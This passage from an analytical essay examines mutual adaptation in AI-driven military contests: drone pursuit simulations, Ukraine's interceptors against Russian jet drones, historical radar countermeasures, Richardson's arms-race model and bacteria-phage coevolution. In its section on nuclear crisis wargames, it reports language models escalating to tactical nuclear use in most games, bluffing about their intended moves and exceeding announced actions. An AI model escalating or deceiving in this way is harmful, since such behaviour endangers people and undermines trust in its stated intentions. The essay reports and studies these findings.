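In the simulator, training settles when the defender guards low 40 percent of the time and the attacker flies low 40 percent of the time. The defender then stops 54 percent of low drones (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30) and 54 percent of high ones (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 70). Neither side can do better by changing its mixture alone, so a tester who froze the defender and trained a new attacker against it in the same simulator would find nothing to exploit.

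Against real attackers that climb late, the defender stops 34 percent (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 50). Of this 20-point drop, 12 points come from the new tactic itself, because even a defender who knew about it could guarantee no more than 42 percent, by guarding low only a fifth of the time. The other 8 points come from training against a faulty model of the attacker. More training in the old simulator would recover none of the 20 points.

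Retraining on recent losses can also overcorrect. If every recorded raid used the late climb, the defender's best response would be to guard high all the time, which stops 50 percent of such raids. The enemy could then go back to flying low, and the defender would stop only 30 percent of its drones.

For example, among the net-carrying drones, pursuers that had practised only against the scripted evader caught it 65 percent of the time, but caught the strongest trained evader in only 3.5 percent of episodes. In most of the other episodes against that evader, a pursuer crashed. Pursuers trained against stored opponents caught the scripted evader 88 percent of the time, so the first group had not learned the best response even to the opponent it practised against. The change of opponent therefore cannot fully explain its failure. Practice against a weak opponent had apparently left it worse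 at flying and catching in general.

Even the best pursuers learned a tactic that could fail outside the simulator. Gavin and Bronz penalised the evader for leaving a small zone in the middle of the arena, to stop it hiding by the walls. The pursuers learned to drive the evader towards the edge of this zone, wait for it to turn back, and catch it there. A real intruder would not be confined in this way, and Gavin and Bronz acknowledge that the restriction is a strong assumption.

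Training against a wider range of opponents helps, as the high catch rates against unfamiliar evaders suggest. But those evaders flew the same kind of drone under the same simulated physics, so they differed only in their tactics. Yin and colleagues raise a similar concern about wargames, where bad weather, a broken bridge or unexpected reinforcements can disrupt a strategy trained without them. They found little research on how programs handle such events.

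### Nuclear crises between language models

In crisis games, the policies decide whether to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated crises between two fictional nuclear powers, each controlled by one of three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

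Both sides move at the same time. On each turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's next action, announces an intended action, which can be a bluff, and then chooses its actual one. There are 30 options, from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. A side wins outright by gaining enough territory, and in 12 of the games the scenario also set a deadline. Occasionally an accident makes a nuclear move more severe than the one the model chose, and only the side responsible is told it was an accident.

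Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes. The game's rules may partly explain this. The side that chooses the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the gap in severity, so a player that backs down while its opponent escalates immediately loses territory. Real leaders may also lose standing by backing down, but they have cities and lives to protect, which Payne's scoring does not count directly.

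Payne claims that credibility can speed up a conflict, whereas people usually expect two sides that believe each other's threats to hold back. The evidence comes mainly from the three games in which a model played itself.

| Pairing | How credible each side found the other | First nuclear step | Length of game | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns | A rising power challenges a declining one |
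| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns | A test of an alliance |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns | Competition for resources |

A "nuclear step" here can be as mild as an alert. In the GPT-5.2 game, neither side went beyond such signals in 40 turns. The two Claude players soon made strategic nuclear threats, and one had won by turn 7.

These results only weakly support a general rule. Of the two pairs with high credibility, one escalated quickly and the other hardly at all, while the pair with low credibility took the first nuclear step soonest. The three games also used different scenarios. They do show that credibility alone doesn't prevent escalation, because it also matters what opponents believe a player will do. Payne makes this point about GPT-5.2, whose opponents believed it would show restraint and so pressed harder. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model.

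The same reputation misled GPT-5.2's opponents when there was a deadline. In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns mostly threatening more than it did. Gemini cited this record of empty threats and forecast a conventional attack. On turn 19, just before time ran out, GPT-5.2 instead chose a wide nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2 won 75 percent of the deadline games. Its opponents could predict fairly accurately how it behaved when it had time to wait, but their predictions failed when the circumstances changed, much as the defender's simulator did in the drone example.

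### Comparing one version with the next

For deterrence, the important question is whether a new version of a model would respond differently in the same crisis, since a state might learn how a rival's system reacts and then face an updated one. The evidence so far is mostly indirect.

The closest thing to a comparison of model versions concerns one stage of training. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier wargame in which language models ran eight simulated countries through a 14-day crisis. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated later. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained on human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and the developer rewards the ones they prefer. This is consistent with retraining changing how a model behaves in a crisis, but the other models also differed from GPT-4-Base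 in other ways, and a developer would not normally release an unfinished version like this one.

Payne does offer some evidence that a developer's models may keep a recognisable style from one generation to the next. In 2025, he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's were cooperative even when it hurt them, and Anthropic's was flexible. Payne sees striking parallels with the newer models in his crisis games. However, the two games are very different, and the parallels rest on broad descriptions. GPT-5.2's behaviour also changed more between games with and without a deadline than any single description of its style would suggest.

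Comparing an old and a new version of a model would need many repeated runs. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, five times each, with different countries in the deciding role. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An analyst who ran each version only once could easily mistake this variation for the effect of an update.

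Models also differed in how consistent their answers were. Gemini gave five identical answers to 72 percent of the escalation prompts, and DeepSeek to 25 percent. A consistent model would be easier for an opponent to predict. But Jensen and colleagues warn against treating consistency as safety, since Gemini also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers.

The form of the test matters at least as much. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In single questions, it chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, as did every other model in that study. In Payne's games, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use 64 percent of the time. The first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of whole games, so they are not directly comparable, but the first result gave little reason to expect the second.

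Jensen and colleagues did not compare successive versions of a model, and they say their findings hold only for the versions they tested. Payne suggests that future work track behaviour across model generations. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary updates make a model's crisis behaviour less predictable than it already is from one run to the next.

Payne also did not retrain the models against each other, so each could adapt only by using its record of the opponent's earlier moves in the same game. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but after moving to nuclear-level actions it went further than announced 60 to 70 percent of the time. Its opponents failed to adjust even though their records showed this pattern. Opponents retrained on those games might have learned to expect it, and Claude's developer could then have changed the pattern in the next version.

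## Fielded systems: how fast armed forces retrain and what the war in Ukraine shows

In the experiments, retraining meant running a program for longer, but an armed force has to record the enemy, label the recordings, train and check a new model, and install it on machines at the front. Ukraine has described much of this process in public, so most of the evidence comes from there.

### Data and models in Ukraine

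Ukrainian companies often sell the learning part of a drone separately, as a compact chip with software and sometimes a camera. The same module can go on a gun turret, a long-range attack drone or a small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by its video feed. CSIS found developers starting with free vision models and using footage from their own missions, social media or the defence ministry. A company can therefore improve how a drone recognises targets without changing the airframe.

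CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The study relies on interviews with officials and manufacturers, and its figures measure the benefit of having the software, not of updating it. Few drones had it at that point. In 2024 Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million the country built that year.

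The Brave1 Dataroom, which Ukrainian state bodies set up with the American company Palantir, is an important source of training data for air defence. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, describes it as a secure environment where companies train and test their models on visual and thermal recordings of flying targets, made in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors. A second platform, Avengers Labs, lets Ukrainian and foreign companies train models on millions of labelled frames from combat flights.

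In March 2026 Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said partners could train models on it without direct access to sensitive information. According to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones collect footage every day, but several developers told the outlet that they did not lack raw footage. Labelling and cleaning it takes the most time and money. One of the developers, who builds drones for the National Guard, said that spotting a Shahed at long range is a different task from tracking a small quadcopter at 200 metres, and that each needs its own training and testing. Developers may therefore have to label more footage when a new type of enemy drone appears.

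Kateryna Stepanenko and Samuel Bendett, analysts of the Russian armed forces, told Euromaidan Press that Russia was behind Ukraine in organising such data and that Russia's systems were a patchwork that mostly served higher commanders.

Training on old recordings can keep a model from forgetting earlier drones, much as playing against stored players did for AlphaStar. But recordings can't respond to a new opponent the way stored players could. Footage of a drone that never met a fast interceptor does not show how it would try to escape one. The recordings are therefore much better for learning to recognise drones than for practising a chase.

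### American plans for faster updates

The US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, made fast updating a goal in its AI strategy of January 9, a memorandum from the secretary to senior leaders. The strategy sets a target of deploying AI companies' latest models within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for future purchases. It also requires officials to measure how long update cycles take, with the aim of "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt."

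The 30-day target concerns commercial models, such as the ones the department is giving to its three million staff. It does not concern the small policies on board a drone. A commercial developer also trains its next model for all its customers, mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with a particular enemy. Swapping in that model changes how a force behaves, but it is not an answer to anything the other side did. An opponent would still face a changed system, and 30 days leaves little time to find out how it differs from the last one. (The memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where it wants obstacles removed.)

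Ender's Foundry, one of seven projects in the strategy, comes closer to mutual retraining. The memorandum describes it in one sentence, as an effort to speed up AI-enabled simulation and the feedback from simulation to development and operations, in order to stay ahead of enemies that also use AI. A related project, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours rather than years. Together the two projects could supply a steady flow of facts about the real opponent, which the simulated contests lacked. Without that flow, faster simulation would only lead a force sooner to a strategy suited to the wrong opponent. The memorandum called for first demonstrations within six months, but it is a statement of aims and gives no measured update times.

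### Interceptor drones against jet-powered drones

Russia's standard long-range attack drone is the Shahed, a propeller-driven Iranian design that it builds as the Geran. In 2026, Ukraine began using interceptor drones against it on a large scale. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors flew nearly 55 percent more sorties in March than in February, and had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week in mid-May, and its attacks then declined noticeably.

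Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Militarnyi's *Russia Has Quintupled Use of Jet-Powered Drones Against Ukraine* (2026) cites Ukraine's air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, on why they were hard to stop. Some reach about 600 km/h, twice the speed of Ukraine's interceptors at the time, and they fly at an altitude of around 5 km, beyond the effective range of machine-gun crews and shoulder-launched missiles. Ihnat attributed the shift to jet power to Ukraine's success against the slower Shaheds. If he is right, the jet-powered drones were close to a best response to Ukraine's interceptors.

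The number of jet drones kept growing, and Ihnat put August's total at more than 2,800, as Первак reported for Radio Svoboda in *Ігнат*. In late August, Russia also began launching drones steadily through the day, mainly at Kyiv, instead of massing them at night as it had before, according to Culverwell (2026) in *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds*.

By then Ukraine had field-tested four new interceptors. One had made its first kills by September 22 and was moving towards mass production, Katola (2026) reported in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. A week later Kyrylo Budanov, head of the president's office, said the new interceptors were in combat testing and the difficulty was making enough of them (NV, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, 2026).

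Meanwhile, Ukraine used the weapons it had against Russia's jet drones. *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (Murdoch, 2026) covers an October 27 General Staff statement that listed F-16 and Mirage fighters, mobile gun crews and interceptor drones among the means used. The fuller Ukrainian summary in h.ua's *Україна збиває майже 60% реактивних «Гераней» за останні три місяці* (2026) adds MiG-29s and anti-aircraft guns such as the Shilka, a Soviet design from the 1960s. In late November, *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) listed six ways Ukraine had brought down jet drones within 13 days, including two new ones, a laser and a ground robot.

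The table shows the share of jet drones that Ukraine stopped. Every figure comes from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to make their defences look good. The periods overlap. The November row comes from Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, and the December row from Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*.

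| Period in 2026 | Jet drones stopped | Who gave the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | About 60% | Ihnat | Первак |
| September | About 55% | President Zelensky | Fenbert |
| One daytime raid, September 30 | 84% | Air force | NV |
| Three months to late October | Nearly 60% (Geran-4 only) | General Staff | Murdoch |
| One week in late November | 77% | General Staff | Vivdych |
| As of December 6 | At least 80% | Commander-in-chief Drapatyi | Fenbert |

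The overall interception rate fell mainly because jet drones replaced slower ones. Harasym and colleagues' weekly chart shows the gap between launches and interceptions widening from June. The rate for jet drones alone was low from the start and began to climb in the autumn. Single raids are a poor guide to that rate. The September 30 raid came days after Zelensky had reported a rate of about 55 percent, and about a third of jet drones still got through in October.

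Some of the official figures are inconsistent. On August 31 Ihnat said that air defence was about 90 percent effective overall, and that about 800 of the last roughly 1,500 drones had been jets. If Ukraine stopped 60 percent of those 800 and all of the others, its overall rate would have been 79 percent. The 90 percent presumably covers a longer period. NV also quotes Zelensky as putting the rate for standard drones in large raids at only 70 percent, but in the raid two days later Ukraine stopped 108 of the 111 non-jet drones, or 97 percent.

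On these figures, Ukraine's interception rate recovered, but this did not clearly reduce the damage because Russia launched more drones. In August, 40 percent of 2,800 drones, or about 1,100, got past the defences. Vivdych counts 255 jet drones that Ukraine did not shoot down in the November week, a pace that would again bring about 1,100 in a month. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports Zelensky's claim that Russian documents show $12 billion of planned spending on jet drones and loitering munitions for 2027, so the number of launches may keep rising.

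Ukraine turned to fighter cannon and Soviet-era guns when its interceptors were too slow, but these older weapons had never left service and the newer methods did not disappear. The slower Shahed offers a better check for a cycle. In a cycle, adapting to jet drones would have weakened Ukraine's defence against propeller drones, and Russia would have gained by going back to them. Drapatyi says that Ukraine now stops 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds. Its air defence has improved against the new drone without getting worse against the old one, which is how historical progress would appear in a cross-version test.

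Russia still sends slower drones, and Harasym and colleagues noted in October that it was sending more of them again. By Vivdych's figures, Russia launched roughly 1,100 jet drones and 800 other drones in the November week. Russia seems to be mixing the two kinds rather than returning to its old strategy. The slow drones rarely get through, but Ukraine has to keep defences against both.

A shortage of air-to-air missiles could also undo the recovery, even if neither side learned anything new. Drapatyi said that Ukraine has trouble getting these missiles for its F-16s, which he said bring down 40 percent of all jet drones. If he meant 40 percent of those launched, the F-16s make half of the interceptions.

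### Jamming, fibre-optic cable and machine vision

A pilot steers an ordinary FPV drone by radio, and a jammer drowns out the signal with noise. The easiest response is to switch to a frequency the jammer doesn't cover. The jammer's owner then has to cover that one too, which spreads its limited power more thinly. This is close to the low-or-high guessing game, with frequencies in place of heights, and an old frequency becomes useful again once the enemy stops jamming it. Both sides in Ukraine have changed frequencies many times, but neither publishes a record of which it used when, so outsiders can't tell how often they return to old ones.

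Machine vision lets a drone steer itself for the last stretch to its target, even if the radio link fails. The pilot picks the target on the screen, and the drone stores its image. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes Ukraine's work on this technology as an adaptation to Russian jamming. Russia fielded it first, on the Lancet-3 attack drone in the second half of 2023, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated their own version in March 2024.

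The early results were poor. In video from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locks onto an armoured vehicle, turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. That summer, a Ukrainian manufacturer blamed slow progress on weak guidance algorithms. In May 2025, after almost two years of testing, a developer still called the technology "raw". He said that drones had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

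CSIS reports a much longer recognition range, averaging 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. The two figures may describe different equipment. The developer said that guidance worked normally on fixed-wing drones, which fly further than quadcopters.

Both armies then turned to fibre-optic drones, a simpler technology that needs no learning system. Each drone unwinds a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so jammers can't disrupt the link. Russia gained an advantage with these drones from mid-2024, and in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War described Ukraine as racing to catch up.

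Wire-guided weapons are decades old, so an old method came back into use in this exchange, and it displaced a learning method for a while. It is less clear whether this is a cycle. The old wire-guided missiles did not send live video back to a pilot kilometres away, and jamming still works against drones that use radio. A full cycle would require one side to give up much of its jamming because the enemy had moved to cable, and the enemy then to go back to radio. The institute's account does not describe a return to radio.

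It concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025, though some were being tested. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert had observed Russia launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in groups of two to six. These drones reportedly navigated by comparing the ground with stored images and chose targets without a final human decision.

### Where the six weeks come from

Reports on the war often say that either side needs six weeks to counter a new technology. The Canadian Press' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026) gives this figure as an average and attributes it to a recent analysis by a French parliamentary committee on foreign affairs and defence. The article does not say which technologies the average covers, what counted as a countermeasure or from what point the time was measured.

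The jet drones show how much those choices matter. If the count begins in June 2026, when Russia launched about 350 of them, Ukraine's new interceptor had its first kills after roughly three months, and the interception rate passed 75 percent after five. But Militarnyi also has a picture of an earlier jet model, the Geran-3, from September 2025. If the count begins then, the same countermeasure took a year. And if firing at jet drones from an F-16 counts as a countermeasure, Ukraine had one from the beginning, but not enough of it.

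Tactics can change much faster. The Latvian security expert Janis Kazocins told the Canadian Press about a Ukrainian system that located drones by their sound so that crews could shoot them down with heavy machine guns. The Russians responded by flying their drones 400 metres higher, out of the guns' range. This change needed no new equipment, and a commander could order it overnight.

Kazocins said that what works today may no longer work in six or eight weeks because software and communications change so quickly. Maria Berlinska, who runs a Ukrainian drone-training project, gave a looser estimate of several months in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. She wants engineers to forecast Russian technology six months to a year ahead, which suggests that some surprises take longer than six weeks to counter.

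Six weeks is therefore believable for software, radio settings and tactics, but much too short for a new aircraft and the factory to build it. The figure has little support as a single average for the whole war.

### How much of this was retraining

Very little of what the two exchanges made visible was the retraining of a model. The table sorts the main changes.

| Change | Side | What changed |
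|---|---|---|
| Flying above machine-gun range | Russia | Tactics |
| Launching through the day | Russia | Tactics |
| Jet engines | Russia | Hardware |
| More fighters and guns against jet drones | Ukraine | New use of old hardware |
| Faster interceptors | Ukraine | Hardware, possibly with retrained software |
| Control by fibre-optic cable | Both | Hardware |
| Machine-vision guidance | Both | A learned model, plus a chip to run it |
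| Recognition models trained on new recordings | Ukraine | Retraining |

An interceptor that flies at 300 km/h cannot catch up from behind with a jet drone flying at 600 km/h, however well its software is trained. It could still meet the drone head-on, but the software would matter more than it does against slower drones because the two would close at 900 km/h. If the interceptor's camera recognised the drone at 1 km, it would have four seconds to steer into its path, compared with seven and a half against a Shahed flying at 180 km/h. A model retrained to recognise jet drones at 2 km would give the interceptor eight seconds. A hardware change on one side can therefore give the other side a new reason to retrain its models.

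Ukraine's defence ministry now reports wider use of AI than the Institute for the Study of War found in 2025. It says dozens of AI and computer-vision systems are in use at the front, and it wants to put them on every drone there. It also says its newest interceptors destroy Shaheds autonomously and one company has automated 95 percent of the interception process. The ministry is describing its own programme, and it doesn't compare drones that have the software with drones that don't.

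The new interceptors, whatever software they carry, had also done little against jets by the autumn. On October 27, h.ua reported that some of the new models had shot down several dozen jet drones. Ihnat's rate for August and Zelensky's for September imply that Ukraine stopped more than 3,000 in those two months, so the early recovery must have come almost entirely from other weapons.

Retraining may still be important. A new jet engine is visible in photographs, but the public cannot see when a recognition model has learned a new paint scheme or heat signature. Such updates may be keeping Ukraine's rate against ordinary Shaheds near 100 percent as each side changes details. But the public figures would look the same if the models had not changed for months. To tell these explanations apart, Ukraine would have to fly old and new software on the same interceptor against the same kind of drone,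 and publish the result.

### Older measurements

Researchers had tried to measure mutual adaptation in war well before anyone retrained a drone. In 2011 the physicist Neil Johnson and co-authors published a study in the journal *Science* of the time between fatal attacks on coalition troops in provinces of Iraq and Afghanistan. They found that the intervals tended to follow

*τₙ = τ₁ n⁻ᵇ,*

where *τ₁* is the first interval, *τₙ* is the *n*th and *b* measures how fast attacks speed up. If the first interval is 100 days and *b* is 0.5, the fourth is 50 days, the 25th is 20 and the 100th is 10. If *b* is zero, the attacks never speed up.

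Johnson and his co-authors explained the pattern with a race between a Red Queen, the insurgents, and a Blue King, the army. They assumed the rate of attacks depends on how far ahead the insurgents are. If the army matches every advance, the lead stays the same and *b* is zero. If the insurgents gain steadily, *b* is one. If each round of adaptation moves the lead up or down at random, the typical lead grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and *b* is 0.5.

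They also found that provinces with a long first interval tended to have a high *b*, so the early attacks gave some indication of the later pace. Part of that link could be a statistical artefact, because errors in estimating a curve's starting point and slope tend to be correlated.

The formula describes the timing of attacks much better than it identifies the cause. Attacks on troops also become more frequent when more troops arrive, whether or not either side has learned anything. Like the interception rate, the interval between attacks is a current score, so a *b* of zero does not show whether both sides kept adapting or neither did.

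The steps are easier to trace in a wartime radio case, because historians have had access to both sides' records. On the night of July 24, 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped bundles of metal-coated paper strips, code-named Window, for the first time. Each strip was about half the wavelength of the German radars, so it reflected their signals strongly, and the screens filled with false echoes. Britain lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5 percent, down from about 6 percent on earlier raids on the city.

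The German air force adapted its tactics within weeks. It sent more fighters to hunt by eye over the burning target, and controllers guided others into the stream of bombers with a running commentary. New equipment took longer, but by early 1944 many German night fighters carried the SN-2, a radar with a much longer wavelength that the short strips barely affected. On the night of March 30, Britain lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg, although moonlight and a long straight route also helped the defenders.

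In July 1944 a German crew landed by mistake at Woodbridge in England with an intact SN-2 radar, and the British soon began dropping longer strips of Window cut to match it. In about a year, Window had surprised the Germans, been countered and become effective again. The British revived the old method by changing the size of the strips, much as the Go attacker used larger rings, but only after they had obtained the current German radar.

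## Whether mutual adaptation becomes a race without end

The contest over Window ended because the war ended. Two rivals that retrain against each other in peacetime have no such end date, and people often call their situation an arms race. That term can refer to three claims. The first is that both sides must keep updating just to maintain their present results. The second is that the systems keep improving in absolute terms, so that each new version would beat all the old ones. The third is that both sides spend more every year.

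### Each claim can hold alone

In the low-or-high guessing game, a side that stops adapting soon loses, but neither side becomes more capable by adapting. If each side updates once a month for $1 million, each spends $12 million a year indefinitely.

A language model that summarises reports for staff officers fits only the second. It improves whenever its commercial developer releases a new version, and other customers pay for most of that development. A force that kept the old version would still get summaries as good as before, because nothing the enemy does makes them worse.

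Spending can also rise alone. Two countries might buy more of the same interceptor every year because their factories lobby for the orders, even though neither country's drones have changed. And the first two claims can hold without the third. In Simione and Nolfi's simulation, predators and prey had to keep adapting, and they improved for tens of thousands of generations while their populations stayed at 80.

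### Richardson's equations

The best-known model of rising arms levels is about a century old. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began work on it while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives it as a pair of equations:

*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

*dy/dt = lx − by + h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, such as their annual spending, and *dx/dt* is how fast *x* grows. The term *ky* is the first country's reaction to its rival's arms. The term *−ax* is fatigue, which is how much the cost of the country's own arms slows further growth. The constant *g* is grievance, which makes a country arm even against an unarmed rival, and is negative if the country is content. The second equation has the same terms for the other country.

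Both levels stop changing at

*x₀ = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)* and *y₀ = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl).*

*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, shows that the countries approach this point if *ab* > *kl*, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction, and move away from it if *ab* < *kl*.

Suppose both countries start at $10 billion a year, with *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 10. The table shows what each then spends, in billions of dollars.

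| Year | Weak reaction (*k* = *l* = 0.5) | Strong reaction (*k* = *l* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 29.5 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 61.5 |
| 3 | 17.8 | 114.5 |
| 5 | 19.2 | 345.5 |

With weak reactions, *ab* is 1 and *kl* is 0.25, so spending levels off at $20 billion. With strong reactions, *kl* is 2.25, and spending ends up doubling about every 1.4 years.

Strong reactions don't always lead to a race. If both countries are content (*g* = *h* = −10), the strong case has an unstable balance point at $20 billion. If each country starts at $21 billion, both arm without limit, but if each starts at $19 billion, both disarm. Neither side has any grievance in this case, which fits Richardson's suspicion that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

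Adding a third rival can also start a race between two countries that were stable as a pair. With *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.6, any two countries would settle, because 1 is greater than 0.36. With three such countries, each reacts to two rivals, and its combined reaction of 1.2 exceeds its fatigue of 1.

Whether a race settles also depends on what each government reacts to. Richardson tried a version in which each country responds to the gap between the two sides, *K*(*y* − *x*), instead of to the rival's level. Spending always settles in that version, and he thought it inadequate because arms races do occur. But governments often want a lead. Before the First World War, Britain aimed for a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. If each country wants to be a fifth larger than the other, the term becomes *K*(1.2*y* − *x*), and in the symmetric case spending grows without limit once *K* is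 more than five times *a*. The Pentagon's aim of updating faster than the enemy can adapt is a goal of this kind, and two rivals cannot both achieve it.

Richardson tested his equations on the alliances that went to war in 1914. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. If the two alliances had the same coefficients, the annual growth of these budgets should increase linearly with their total. The four points he could plot fell very close to a straight line.

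Four points are few, however, and Smith explains that the same growth could come from pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry. Surveys of later research have found limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan fitted the equations comparatively well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are more useful for working out what would make a race grow without limit than for predicting one.

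### What retraining could change

If retraining makes extra capability cheaper, fatigue falls. In the weak-reaction case, cutting *a* and *b* from 1 to 0.4 would reduce *ab* to 0.16, below the *kl* value of 0.25, and a previously stable pair would start to race. Stronger reactions to each new enemy version would raise *k* and *l*, with the same effect.

Speed alone does not have this effect. If both sides do everything twice as fast, *ab* and *kl* both quadruple, so a pair that would have settled still settles, but in half the time.

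Shorter delays might even help spending settle. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied a version in which governments respond to arms levels after a delay. Even when *ab* > *kl*, spending settles only if the delay is below a threshold, which their formula puts at about 1.05 years for the weak-reaction numbers above. With a longer delay, any gap between the two sides swings back and forth by growing amounts.

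Faria and Martynyuk's conclusion that peace is impossible beyond this threshold is too strong, because their equations assume that each government also responds late to its own spending. If each government responded late only to its rival, no delay could destabilise a pair with *ab* > *kl*.

Learning systems may also break an assumption of Richardson's model. According to Smith, Brito and Intriligator argue that the model assumes constant or declining returns to further effort. Under increasing returns, an arms race can settle at several levels of armament, and arms control might move both sides from a high level to a low one. The weaker side also has a reason to switch to a different kind of weapon. A trained policy has increasing returns to some degree, since training it costs money but copying it to another thousand drones costs very little.

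Fitting the equations to budgets can also miss a race, because capability can rise while budgets stay flat if updates keep getting cheaper.

### Bacteria and the viruses that infect them

Biologists have measured capability more directly in bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. Bacteria evolve resistance, and phages evolve ways around it. Both survive freezing, so researchers can revive an old population and test it against a newer opponent. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* describes this "time-shift" experiment, which is a cross-version test with living organisms.

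In 2002 Buckling and Rainey reported that the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and one of its phages (viruses that infect bacteria) escalated over time, with the bacteria resisting more kinds of phage and the phages infecting more kinds of bacteria. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) reviews later, longer experiments, in which the escalation levelled off after about 250 bacterial generations. After that, phages evolved to infect whichever bacteria were common, which gave rare bacteria an advantage until they became common in turn.

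Hall and co-authors attributed the slowdown to the growing disadvantages of being a generalist (*Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, 2011). Bacteria become resistant by altering surface molecules that they also need for other purposes, and phages that can infect many kinds of bacteria seem to grow more slowly.

Suppose resistance to one more phage saves 10 percent of a bacterial population but slows its growth by 4 percent. That resistance will spread, but the next one won't if it saves the same share and slows growth by 12 percent. Bacteria then do better by dropping their resistance to phages that have become rare, which lets those phages return. If new defences and attacks had no drawbacks, nothing would stop each side from adding them to the ones it already had.

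*Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* (Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, 2014) tested how food affects the balance between escalation and fluctuation in bacteria and the phages that infect them. The researchers kept six populations on a rich diet and six on a poor one, then matched 120 phage samples against 120 bacterial samples from each population. Phages and bacteria escalated in five of the six well-fed populations but only two of the six poorly fed ones. In three of the other four poorly fed populations, resistance and infectivity rose and fell without a trend.

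Their model suggests two reasons. Resistance reduces bacteria's fitness less when food is plentiful. Food also supports larger populations, in which bacteria meet phages more often and gain more from resistance. But the experiment lasted only about 80 bacterial generations, judging by how often the researchers diluted the cultures. The well-fed populations might have stopped escalating later, as the populations in Hall and co-authors' experiment did.

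Escalation seems less likely outside the laboratory. In soil, where resistance reduced the bacteria's fitness much more, coevolution between the same bacterium and phage fluctuated from the start. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that phages on horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and did worse against those from four months earlier.

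In early experiments with the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the contest usually ended when the bacteria evolved a resistance that the phage could not overcome. But in a later experiment, a phage evolved a way to attach to a different molecule on the cell surface, and an extended arms race followed. Similarly, the switch to jet-powered drones opened a new contest with Ukraine's air defence after slower drones had stopped getting through.

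Weapons also lose some performance when they are made to handle a wider range of threats. An extra sensor makes an interceptor heavier, and the repaired Go program lost most of its games against the version it had started from. Software may avoid some of these losses, because a force can store an old policy and reload it when an old threat returns, whereas a bacterium that loses a resistance has to evolve it again. Escalation in software could therefore last longer than in the test-tube experiments, at least until the drone's chip can no longer hold all the policies.

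### The case for endless racing

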